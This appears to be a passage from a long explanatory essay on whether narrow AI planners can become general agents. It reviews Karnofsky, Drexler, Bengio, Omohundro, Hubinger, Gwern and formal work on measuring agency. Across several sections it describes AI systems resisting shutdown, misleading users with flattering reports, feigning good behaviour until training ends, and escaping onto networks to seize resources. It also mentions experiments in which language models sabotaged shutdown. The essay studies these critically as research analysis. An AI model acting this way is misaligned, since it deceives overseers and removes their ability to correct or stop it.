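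Some commenters objected that a program told to do a bounded task and stop doesn't need an agent that carries on. One remarked that Google Maps, when asked for directions to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. Others replied that a program that stops after suggesting a plan may still have suggested a dangerous one, and that Google had narrowed the search to roads and cars in advance. The difficult part is narrowing it safely for a general planner. Another commenter complained that the whole scenario was too vague to teach much, since real tools develop gradually from earlier tools that never behaved this way. A defender replied that the argument certainly held in a toy case, and that working out how far it generalised would be a much longer project.

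The discussion also included an example of deception. A program compares two descriptions of the same plan, in which people give the program resources and make it an agent. One description is honest, and the other promises everyone a hug and a pony. People would stop the plan if they read the honest description, so the program scores the misleading one higher and reports it. This happens only if the program's objective depends on what people do after reading the report.

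### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes scoring advice by the result it would have if the client followed it, so that a program gains nothing by exaggerating. Suppose a route would save a driver 10 minutes, and a plain description gives a 50% chance that the driver will take it, for an expected saving of 5 minutes. An exaggerated description that raises the chance to 90% raises the expected saving to 9 minutes, so a program that maximises the expected result will exaggerate. Under Drexler's proposal, both descriptions score 10 minutes.

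This largely answers the worry about deliberate manipulation, if developers use the conditional score. Drexler warns that they may not, because companies competing for users have a reason to favour advice that people find appealing. The conditional score also doesn't improve a bad plan. In the disease example, the program could still recommend something terrible that satisfies the stated objective, though it would have no incentive to hide it.

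Drexler's larger proposal is to build a collection of services, each for a bounded task, instead of a single general agent. Together they could do everything such an agent could, including developing new services when people ask for them. No single service needs every ability, since tasks such as driving and proving theorems require different ones. People could test the services separately, compare rival designs and use one system to check another. Some services, such as the program in a self-driving car, would themselves be agents, but with stable and limited jobs.

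Scott Alexander reviewed the report favourably in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019). He compared the services to a car, a crane and a gun, which together outdo the human body at running, lifting and fighting, though no single machine does all three. A superhuman version of Google Translate would likewise only translate. But he doubted that every task can be divided among such narrow services. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for instance, offers few past cases to learn from and seems to need common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler answers that a program with such broad knowledge could still be a service.

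Alexander's most serious objection was that if services that advise people achieve less than an agent would, somebody will eventually build the agent. He wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler disagrees partly because he distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects people to hand tactical decisions, such as how to guide a missile or trade shares, over to programs because speed matters. Strategic decisions leave time for thought, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest an excellent option, so leaders lose little by making the choice themselves.

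That is plausible for a head of government with a week to decide, but less so for ordinary office work, where few decisions are urgent and most are too small to be worth reviewing. Drexler also concedes elsewhere in the report that somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services linked together could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

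### Limiting actions, goals or breadth

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control catastrophically, so removing any one would prevent most such escapes.

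A narrow autonomous program pursues a goal within a single specialism. Bengio and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example, and think such programs might be safe to operate if both their knowledge and their actions stay within that specialism. They add that some risk remains, and that several narrow systems might collude.

Their own proposal, Scientist AI, would have broad abilities but no goal. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Every question has a single correct probability given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real system would only approximate this. People could guard against self-fulfilling forecasts by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Such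 a forecast would often be less useful to drivers, because travel times depend on how many of them follow the same advice.

Bengio and colleagues present a research plan, not a working system, and say that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised theories. They also describe how a user could turn the system into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer and feeds back what happened. The combination would have a goal and a way to act, although the system inside only estimates probabilities. They suggest using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, and say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

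### Where the analogy with Google Maps holds

Karnofsky's premises fare very differently in a road planner and in a program that plans for people and the wider world.

| Premise | Road planner | Planner for people and the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers can separate scoring from acting | Holds | Often holds, but a user can reconnect the two with a short program |
| The program does not choose its wording for its effect on the reader | Holds, since the report is a line on a map | Fails if the objective covers what users do after reading |
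| Existing data and a few safe actions are enough | Mostly holds, since traffic reports arrive anyway | Often fails, since new problems can need new experiments |
| A person can judge the plan | Mostly holds, though no driver can see the effect on a whole city's traffic | Fails where nobody can check the reasoning |
| Advice is enough | Holds for people willing to drive | Fails where decisions are too fast or too many to review |

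Most of the failures in the right-hand column come from what the planner's model contains and how hard its plans are to check, not simply from letting the program act. A robotaxi acts without asking anyone, but it has no more incentive than a satnav to mislead people unless its model represents their beliefs and its objective rewards changing them. A program that only gives advice can still manipulate its readers if its makers score it by what those readers do.

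### What companies built

Karnofsky thought that tools should be the default picture of AGI, while Gwern expected buyers to prefer agents. The early chatbots of the 2020s fitted Karnofsky's picture fairly well. They could discuss almost any subject, but they answered in text and left the user to act. Their breadth came largely from learning to predict human writing, without experimenting on the world. This counts against a strong reading of Gwern's claim that the most capable systems have to be agents. But GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, imitated agents so well after learning only to predict text that Gwern began to take seriously the idea that a tool could contain its own planner.

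The market then moved in the direction he had predicted. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents, and by 2026 such agents were on sale for writing software and for office work. Companies built them much as Karnofsky's scheme implies, by adding software that carries out what a model's text proposes. Many coding agents let the user choose whether the program asks before running each command. Scoring and acting were indeed separable, which made agents as well as tools easy to build.

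Armstrong's mechanism played no visible part in this. Customers would pay for a program that finished the job, so the companies did not need a program to recommend that it be allowed to act. Tools that only advise have survived where acting would require a different product. In 2026, for example, Google Maps still displays a route but does not drive the car.

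## Thought experiments about hidden and self-directed programs

Karnofsky and his critics argued about programs that people would build on purpose, but other writers have imagined programs that do things their makers never intended. In some of these thought experiments, a program pursues a harmless goal by harmful means. In others, a program runs undetected inside a neural network, a simulation or the internet. Each conclusion depends on assumptions about the program, some of which are false for a narrow program such as a route planner.

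### A chess robot that resists being switched off

The American computer scientist Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without any hostility to people, because it couldn't win games while switched off.

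Suppose the robot wins ten games a day, its objective is the number of wins over the coming year, and a technician plans to switch it off tonight. If it keeps playing, it finishes with 10 wins, compared with 3,649 if it first spends the time of one game locking the door and this keeps the technician out all year. A planner that maximises wins locks the door for the same reason that A* takes a faster road. Staying switched on is then an instrumental goal, something a program pursues only because it helps with another goal.

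Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that the chess robot would even kill a technician who kept coming back, because nothing in its objective counts against murder. It would rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. He allowed for exceptions, such as a program whose goal is to switch itself off, but thought they were rare.

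Most chess programs are nothing like this, but in *AGI-08 Talk*, a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) drew on economics to argue that powerful ones would be. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles. He reasoned that a program that can inspect and rewrite itself would remove such faults, and concluded that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would end up maximising a consistent objective. Later theorems on instrumental goals make parts of this argument precise.

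The conclusion also requires the robot's model to contain the switch, the technician, and the fact that a switched-off robot plays no games. An ordinary chess program's model contains only the pieces on the board. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, bases its whole reply on this difference. It argues that a chess program's goal is defined relative to the game and has no meaning outside it, so extra computing power cannot lead the program to search outside it. The post adds that it would be unsurprising if a military drone that had been taught chess killed its opponent, because the drone could already identify and kill people.

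The post calls the robot's escape from the game impossible by definition, which is slightly too strong. A program's moves have physical effects that its model leaves out, and training can favour moves because of those effects. One program evolved to play tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board won by making the board so large that rival programs crashed, and it didn't need a model of computer memory to do this.

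*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training on legal moves doesn't push a program towards trying to win in the wider world, because many different objectives would lead to the same legal moves and only a few of them would amount to trying to win in that sense. The post also lists things that a program trying to win might do but chess programs don't, such as seeking out extra games or baiting weak opponents into mistakes.

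A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) replied that chess programs do pursue goals, but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could list and check them all. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that enough optimisation would make a chess program dangerous. The post's author answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs, since a language model that learned chess would not come to prefer chess in the rest of its work. Chess programs are safe under both explanations, but the explanations differ for a program with narrow training and a huge range of outputs, such as one that writes mathematical proofs. The staff member thought that most of those would be safe too.

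In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complained that very smart people kept rejecting a simple argument: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while switched off, you should try to stay on. But a program can act on this argument only if it represents being off. *The shutdown problem*, a recent philosophy paper, still relies on Omohundro's argument, but applies it to future agents that could copy themselves to new servers or make threats. It is much more plausible that those agents would represent being off.

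It is also more plausible for language models, which learn from text that describes computers and switches. The newsletter Human Progress published a claim that no chess engine will resist being switched off just before it delivers mate, and that language models are equally indifferent to interruption. A reader replied by citing experiments by Palisade Research in which several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism.

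### A device that makes wishes come true

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a device with no mind at all, called an Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. The pump does not understand English, so the owner identifies the mother with a photograph and a scanner, and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The building then explodes and throws her body clear.

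The pump did what the user specified, and the specification did not require her to be alive. Adding that condition would still leave out whether she was injured and what happened to everyone else. Yudkowsky argues that people use a great many values to judge an outcome but mention hardly any of them when they ask for one. He sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely ask to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. A route planner is the third kind, because the worst it can do if its objective leaves out the school is send cars past it.

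The pump has a fixed goal but is not narrow, because it can reach that goal through any physical event near the building. The story assumes that the pump will produce a bizarre event instead of an ordinary rescue. Readers have objected that firefighters carry people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. The pump reruns events until one run avoids a reset, so the chance of each outcome is proportional to its original chance multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset.

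Without the pump, there might be a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters would carry the mother 30 metres away, and a 1 in a million chance that an explosion would throw her more than 100 metres. The user sets the pump to accept any run that puts her more than 100 metres away and to reset most of the others.

| Chance of a reset if she is within 100 metres | Chance that the building explodes |
|---|---|
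| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 99% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9999% | About 1 in 2 |
| 99.999999% | About 99 in 100 |

If the user asks for only 25 metres, the firefighters' rescue also meets the target. The chance of an explosion is then about 1 in 100,000, even if the pump resets every other run. The objection is therefore right about a weak pump, and about a strong one with a modest target. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds when the pump is strong and the target is extreme. A planner that always takes the highest-scoring option also selects strongly, but only among the actions on its list.

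Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, raised a different objection to stories in which an AI designed to be friendly does something dreadful. He argued that such an AI would be logically incoherent, and would probably detect the incoherence and modify itself to remove it. This argument may partly apply to a program that understands what people mean, although understanding a wish helps only if the program's objective makes it act on that understanding. It does not apply to the pump, which understands nothing, or to narrow programs. A*, for example, has no separate representation of what the driver wanted that could conflict with the road weights.

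### A text predictor and a short program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) starts with a language model that seems to have no goal. Veedrac removes the usual reasons for worry. The model has no wants, no memory between answers, and no information about which computer it runs on. In a single answer it can do no more than a person could think through in about ten seconds.

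In one thought experiment, a user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a few lines of code that prompt a language model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run every program it returns. The model is predicting what a helpful assistant would write, without any scheme behind it, and an assistant who knew about such models might well recommend using one.

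The user reads the code and does not run it, but Veedrac describes what might have happened otherwise. The code might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Alternatively, one of the new programs might have added a way to track the remaining time, another might have recorded all the results in a shared database, and the best-organised group might have shut down the rest. A large system would then be pursuing paperclips, even though no answer took more than ten seconds' thought and the model inside the system had not changed.

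Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean being very good at finding answers that work. A strong enough search for such answers will find agents, because agents are an effective way to get things done, whether or not the program doing the search wants anything. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, since it can recommend calling a different model. Armstrong's tool recommended its own promotion because its plan included itself, but Veedrac's model has no information about itself beyond a line in the prompt calling it a language model.

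The model could write about a wide range of subjects but could not act, and that limit disappears when a person runs its code. Veedrac concedes that users can more easily refuse to run the code when no agent is trying to persuade them. But that refusal was a better safeguard in 2022 than it is now, because companies now sell software that runs what a model writes.

Many short answers also have to combine into one long, competent plan. If a plan needs 50 programs in a row to work, each with probability 0.9, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If the system can detect failures and try each program up to three times, each program succeeds with probability 0.999 and the plan succeeds about 95% of the time. The 95% figure assumes that attempts fail independently, but a misunderstanding shared by every copy of the model would make all three attempts fail.

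The story is less convincing about how good the model's answers need to be. A model trained to predict text gives likely answers, which are not always the best ones. Veedrac admits that nothing in the training selected for answers so far beyond those in the training text, and calls it pure coincidence that a self-improving agent is such a good answer to the user's question. The argument therefore applies to models whose skill goes well beyond what they learned to imitate, and the story gives no reason to expect that from prediction alone.

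### A planner that nobody wrote

Training could also put a search inside a program without anyone intending it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Training is itself a search through possible weights, and it may settle on weights that make the network carry out a second search every time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues called this inner search a mesa-optimiser, and a plainer name is hidden planner.

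A network that learns to drive in one town could store the correct turn for each junction and destination. To do the same for a thousand towns, each with a thousand junctions and a thousand destinations, it would have to store a billion turns. A single search procedure would work in all of these towns and in new ones. Training that favours compact solutions may therefore favour a hidden planner.

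The planner's objective may differ from the one its makers used in training. If every destination in training had a large car park beside it, a planner that looks for car parks would score the same as one that looks for destinations. The difference would appear only in a town where the two are far apart. Programmers cannot find the search by reading their code, because nobody wrote it, and tests that resemble the training will not reveal the difference in objectives.

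Hubinger and colleagues also described a case in which the planner behaves well as part of its plan. If its model includes the training procedure, and its objective concerns what happens after training, its best plan may be to give the trainers what they want until training ends. The planner would need the same kind of knowledge that the chess robot needs in order to resist. A network that receives only pictures of streets has little information from which to model its own training.

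The argument doesn't establish that training will produce a planner. A rule of thumb such as "turn towards the destination" may score nearly as well as a planner with much less calculation. How often training produces planners is an empirical question, and researchers have since looked for them inside some real networks.

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argued that a narrow program cannot become a general agent by improving itself. An agent can correct its beliefs by observing the world, but it can get new desires only by deriving them from those it already has or through an outside influence. By "desire" they mean a disposition to act, with no feeling attached. They call a desire productive if it can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. The chess program AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a particular pawn from its desire for a winning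 position, but it cannot derive a desire to find opponents, however well it plays.

Jebari and Lundborg apply this to an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a program moves a game character through a maze, where it saves sheep and can be killed by a wolf. Tegmark described the program as learning to preserve itself. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned a sequence of moves that scores well, and would not avoid a new predator in the same maze. They accept that a program told to maximise the number of paperclips in the world might well develop a desire for self-preservation, because that goal applies almost everywhere.

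*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* raises the problem of where a program's first desire comes from. A network that learns the video game StarCraft starts with no goal and ends up playing to win because training changes its weights. In a complex enough environment, the same training procedure might produce a general agent. Whether that agent's first desire counts as coming from within depends on whether the training procedure is part of the agent.

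Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences, including natural selection, but they consider natural selection a slow and inefficient way to create general agents unless researchers guide it. Their argument works well for a finished satnav whose planner never changes, but it gives much less assurance about a network still in training on a wide range of tasks.

### A civilisation inside a simulation

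The story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts humanity in the position of the hidden program. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern timed to reach Earth. They deliver 4,194,304 bits over about a month and a half, and a second batch arrives ten years later. The batches are frames of a moving picture from a universe with different physics. People work out much of that physics and become reasonably sure that they live in a simulation on the senders' computer long before the senders try to teach them the word "rock".

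Humanity pretends to be stupid so that the senders won't notice their mistake. It gains access to their network, learns their science, and gets an unsuspecting outsider to start building machines for it. This takes three of the senders' days from the first conversation, or half a billion years inside the simulation.

Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations, and that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million. The story also describes a failure of oversight. The senders can stop the simulation whenever they like, but they judge it by its messages, and the people inside have had centuries to plan each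 one.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment depends on an enormous advantage in speed, a great deal of computing power, and people who keep to one plan for half a billion years. He measures his civilisation against Solomonoff induction, an ideal procedure that weighs every computable explanation of the data and that no real computer could run.

The best reply in the case of narrow programs comes from his own account of the limits, where he notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A route planner may receive millions of bits about traffic, but they contain very little information about the staff who could switch it off, and the planner has no procedure for forming hypotheses about those staff. The hidden party in the story never had to develop beyond a narrow program, because the simulation contained general intelligences from the start.

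### Programs hidden on a network

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) is a short story about a program called HQU that begins as an experiment. A researcher starts an overnight training run and goes out to the bars. The run evolves neural networks that earn rewards in simulated games, and its tasks grow to include predicting text, writing programs and using live websites. During the night, HQU develops a model of a world that includes HQU as an agent. Gwern describes this with a pun: "HQU now has an I." The model also represents the reward as software running on a computer.

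HQU then processes a text about Clippy, a fictional AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, and assigns a probability of about 1 in 100,000 to being Clippy itself. The gain from seizing control of its own reward would be so large that even this small chance affects its choices. If the gain were a billion times the usual reward, for example, that chance would make it worth 10,000 usual rewards on average. Each Clippy-like choice counts as further evidence that HQU is Clippy, so the probability rises. The program breaks into a badly secured website, copies itself to another computer and buys more computing power with stolen money. Meanwhile, the researcher is asleep and the training logs show only a small bump.

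HQU's makers had trained it broadly, on language, programming and the web, before it had an "I". Gaining an "I" gave it a model that includes itself and the machines it depends on, which the chess robot also needed. Gwern offers several possible causes, including a small improvement in the network's design and a hardware fault, but doesn't choose one. He writes that such a breakthrough was unlikely in so small a model, so the most important step in the story depends on luck.

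The step from reward to takeover is also open to doubt. HQU bases its estimates of reward on tasks it has already performed, and none of them rewarded it for seizing a computer. Its estimate for a takeover would extrapolate far outside its experience, and could as easily be much too low as much too high. The careless oversight is easier to believe, because live internet access and logs that nobody reads at 3 a.m. require no breakthrough.

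*Webmind Says Hello*, by the novelist Robert J. Sawyer, appeared in June 2009 on the last page of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Sawyer (2009), in the blog post *Wake in major computing publication*, called it a fanciful piece based on notions from his novel *Wake*. It is written as an email, dated October 2012, in which a mind called Webmind introduces itself to the technologist Bill Joy, one of 100 million recipients.

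In the story, Webmind uses idle computing cycles across the internet to get past security measures, but it arose from packets, the small blocks of data that networks carry. Each packet normally has a counter that falls at every relay, and the network discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. Billions of packets in the story have faulty counters that never reach zero. As these packets circulate, they behave like cellular automata, sets of simple cells that change by fixed rules based on their neighbours' states, and a consciousness emerges from the patterns.

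The packets in Sawyer's story have no goal, so the story begins without a narrow autonomous program. Sawyer goes from packets to a mind in a single sentence. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation, given the right starting pattern, but Sawyer doesn't explain why stray packets would fall into a pattern that computes anything useful. HQU at least had a training procedure that kept the better versions. Real computer worms have spread across networks without a mind or anyone directing them.

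An essay in *Communications of the ACM* warned that it is gullible to expect large-scale intelligence to emerge from the internet's connections. It mainly argued that people who believe this may make themselves "significantly stupider" so that an algorithm looks smart, and may undervalue human work. These risks are a reason to be suspicious of claims about such an intelligence, but they don't show that it is impossible.

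### How often the assumptions hold

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined Omohundro's paper and four other well-known predictions. They judged the paper much better as a warning of what general AIs could do than as a statement of what they would necessarily do. Their method includes stating the assumptions that a prediction's author left unsaid. This usually weakens the prediction by limiting it to futures in which those assumptions hold, but it also makes the prediction more likely to be true.

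The remaining claim about the chess robot is conditional. If a program maximises the number of games it will win, its model includes the switch, and it has an easy way to keep people from the switch, then its best plan includes doing so. Critics of the chess robot did not dispute this claim, but objected that chess programs do not meet its conditions. A thought experiment can establish a conditional claim like this one. It can also reveal a condition that nobody had noticed, as Veedrac's story did by showing how much depends on the user's decision to run the code.

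A thought experiment cannot establish how often its conditions hold. If an outcome needs four conditions, and each holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, the outcome occurs about 66% of the time. If each holds half the time, it occurs about 6% of the time. Vivid detail doesn't provide these figures and can distort a reader's guess, because every added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. HQU needed a lucky breakthrough, live internet access, a badly secured website and a sleeping researcher, all in one night. The same outcome might come about in other ways, though, so it may be more likely than the story. Estimating how often a trained program's model includes its own off switch requires experiments on trained programs.

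## Formal results on goals, models and agency

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only if its model includes the switch and its objective rewards staying on. Since Omohundro gave this example, researchers have tried to define "agent", "goal" and "model" precisely enough to measure the things they describe or prove results about them. Some of this work is about how to recognise an agent from the outside, and the rest is about what a capable agent must know and which actions most objectives would favour.

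### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that agents act for reasons, so they would act differently if they knew that the world worked differently. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that gives an action for each situation, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

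The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. An experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts choosing left, its policy depends on where the cheese is likely to be.

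The experimenter can also test which outcome the mouse is pursuing by handing out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They proved that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that agents find the best response to every change they learn about.

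A thermostat fails this test. If its heater were replaced with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, making it colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs that learn from rewards. They count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, because it would behave differently only after retraining.

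A route planner passes the test, within limits. On the earlier map, the fastest route from S to G was S–B–A–G, at 8 minutes. If the road from B to A slows from 1 minute to 5 and the map records this, A* returns S–A–G, at 9 minutes. The route changes without any change to the code because the planner works it out from the map each time. A table of turns copied from the planner's old answers would fail, so the test can distinguish between two programs that gave the same routes on the old map.

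The planner adapts only to changes that its map can represent. If the airline starts closing check-in an hour earlier, a traveler who arrives at the usual time may miss it, but the planner still returns the same route. A general-purpose agent can read about the new closing time and plan an earlier departure. Its weights are fixed, like those of any other trained program, but it can take in new facts through the text it reads. Its use of those facts has to be tested case by case, because a program can process a warning and still carry on as before.

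*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) divides this definition into three abilities, each a matter of degree: choosing actions towards an objective, representing the outcomes of actions, and adapting when those outcomes change. The paper also excludes the thermostat. It rates an autonomous car above a language model on the second ability, because the car's software models what steering and braking do, while the language model is credited only with correlations between prompts and responses. That judgment is about a bare language model, and other researchers have reported signs of richer models inside such networks. If the rating is right, though, a narrow program can model the effects of its actions better than a much more general one.

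### Judging a program by its record

Sometimes experimenters can't change what a program's actions do and have only a record of its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways to describe such a record. A device description gives an output for each input. An agent description gives a function that the system optimises, and the outputs follow from that function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, given the observer's starting assumptions. They illustrate the method with an object moving around a toy grid.

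Suppose a car passes ten junctions with two roads at each, and takes the faster road every time. If the device description makes every pattern of turns equally likely, it gives this record a probability of 1 in 1,024. An agent description that gives the faster road a 95% chance at each junction gives the record a probability of about 60%. An observer who began with even odds should now favour "agent" by about 600 to 1.

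The odds would be less than 2 to 1 after a single junction, and also after all ten if the observer had started with a thousand equally likely goals and the other 999 predicted the turns no better than chance. The result depends heavily on which goals the observer considered plausible beforehand. Kenton and colleagues add that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

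MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score from a similar idea. For a proposed goal, they construct a model of behaviour for every possible level of success at it, making each model as random as that level allows. They then take the model that best predicts the system's actual choices and measure how much better it does than guessing. They call the result maximum-entropy goal-directedness, since entropy is a measure of randomness. For a choice between two actions, where the system takes the better one with probability p, the score is:

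p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

The score measures how well the cheese explains the mouse's movements, whether towards it or away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese, or always runs away from it, scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the score, and no system can score above zero for a goal it can't influence.

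The maximum score rises with the number of choices. A planner that takes the uniquely best road at 20 two-way junctions would score about 13.9, far more than the mouse. A working thermostat also gets the maximum score for its choice between on and off, although it fails the causal test. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a program is general, or that it would adapt if its actions had different effects.

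The method can also search for an unknown goal by trying a family of goals and keeping the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using this on a content recommender when people suspect it of changing its users' preferences but don't know in what direction.

### How much depends on the observer

All these methods need someone to choose the variables, the goals or the starting assumptions. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They take four conditions from earlier work on agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a reference frame, their name for the set of choices an observer makes beforehand.

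Abel and colleagues argue that a system's boundary, the source of its actions, its goals and whether it adapts all depend on the observer's choices. An observer could draw the boundary around a satnav alone, or around the satnav and its driver, who together can steer a car. The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged about their own test. People can describe even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and an objective that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour. One observer may call a fixed rule adaptive because it gives different outputs for different inputs, while another may disagree because the same input always gets the same output. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work.

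Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the maximum-entropy score. They put the mouse in one grid with no cheese and another where both directions lead into a black hole. In both grids, purposeful and random movement are indistinguishable. They regard these as technical faults and easy to repair.

Rajcic and Søgaard think it is much harder to decide how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same movements fit all three. If there is a second mouse, each mouse's best move can depend on what the other will do, and the computation needed to predict what goal-directed mice would do grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the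 system.

MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this. They built their score on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Experiments can also rule out some goals, though none will rule out all but one. Swapping the cheese for bread distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to stop being hungry. "Arrive as soon as possible" and "arrive as soon as possible by road" fit a satnav equally well until a flood closes the roads.

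Some biologists want a stricter concept that doesn't depend on the observer. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that calling every system with a preferred state an agent erases the distinction between a system's own norms and functions that its users impose. A user or designer gives a thermostat its function, while the parts of a living cell maintain the cell that keeps them working. By that standard, the satnav isn't an agent, and a general-purpose agent running on servers that a company maintains probably isn't one either.

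If the sceptics are right, nobody can establish whether a satnav is an agent without choosing a frame of reference. People can still compare programs within one frame, just as everyone who measures a train passenger's speed from the platform gets the same answer, even though someone measuring from the train gets a different one. They could set the frame by agreeing on a list of goals and a list of changes to the world, then record which goals each program achieves and which changes it adapts to. The satnav would do well only on roads, while a general-purpose agent would do at least passably on many of the other items.

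Narrow and general programs still differ in breadth, but there is no natural point at which one becomes the other. The comparison also depends on a sensible list. If the list contained only roads, the two programs would look alike, so people worried about spending or shutdown have to include bank accounts and off switches.

### What a competent agent must know

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned a model of the world, even if nobody designed it to.

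"World model" here means a table that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Other researchers use the term for video generators and learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes its meaning as still surprisingly ambiguous.

The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent has at least two actions, the probabilities of their outcomes don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is either an ordered list of subgoals (such as reaching the depot, then the petrol station, then home) or a choice between several such lists. The goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest list.

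Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for some regret, a shortfall from the best possible performance. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent achieves it at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues showed that someone who can see only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate every probability P in the table. The error is at most:

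√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an outcome that happens half the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.071 |

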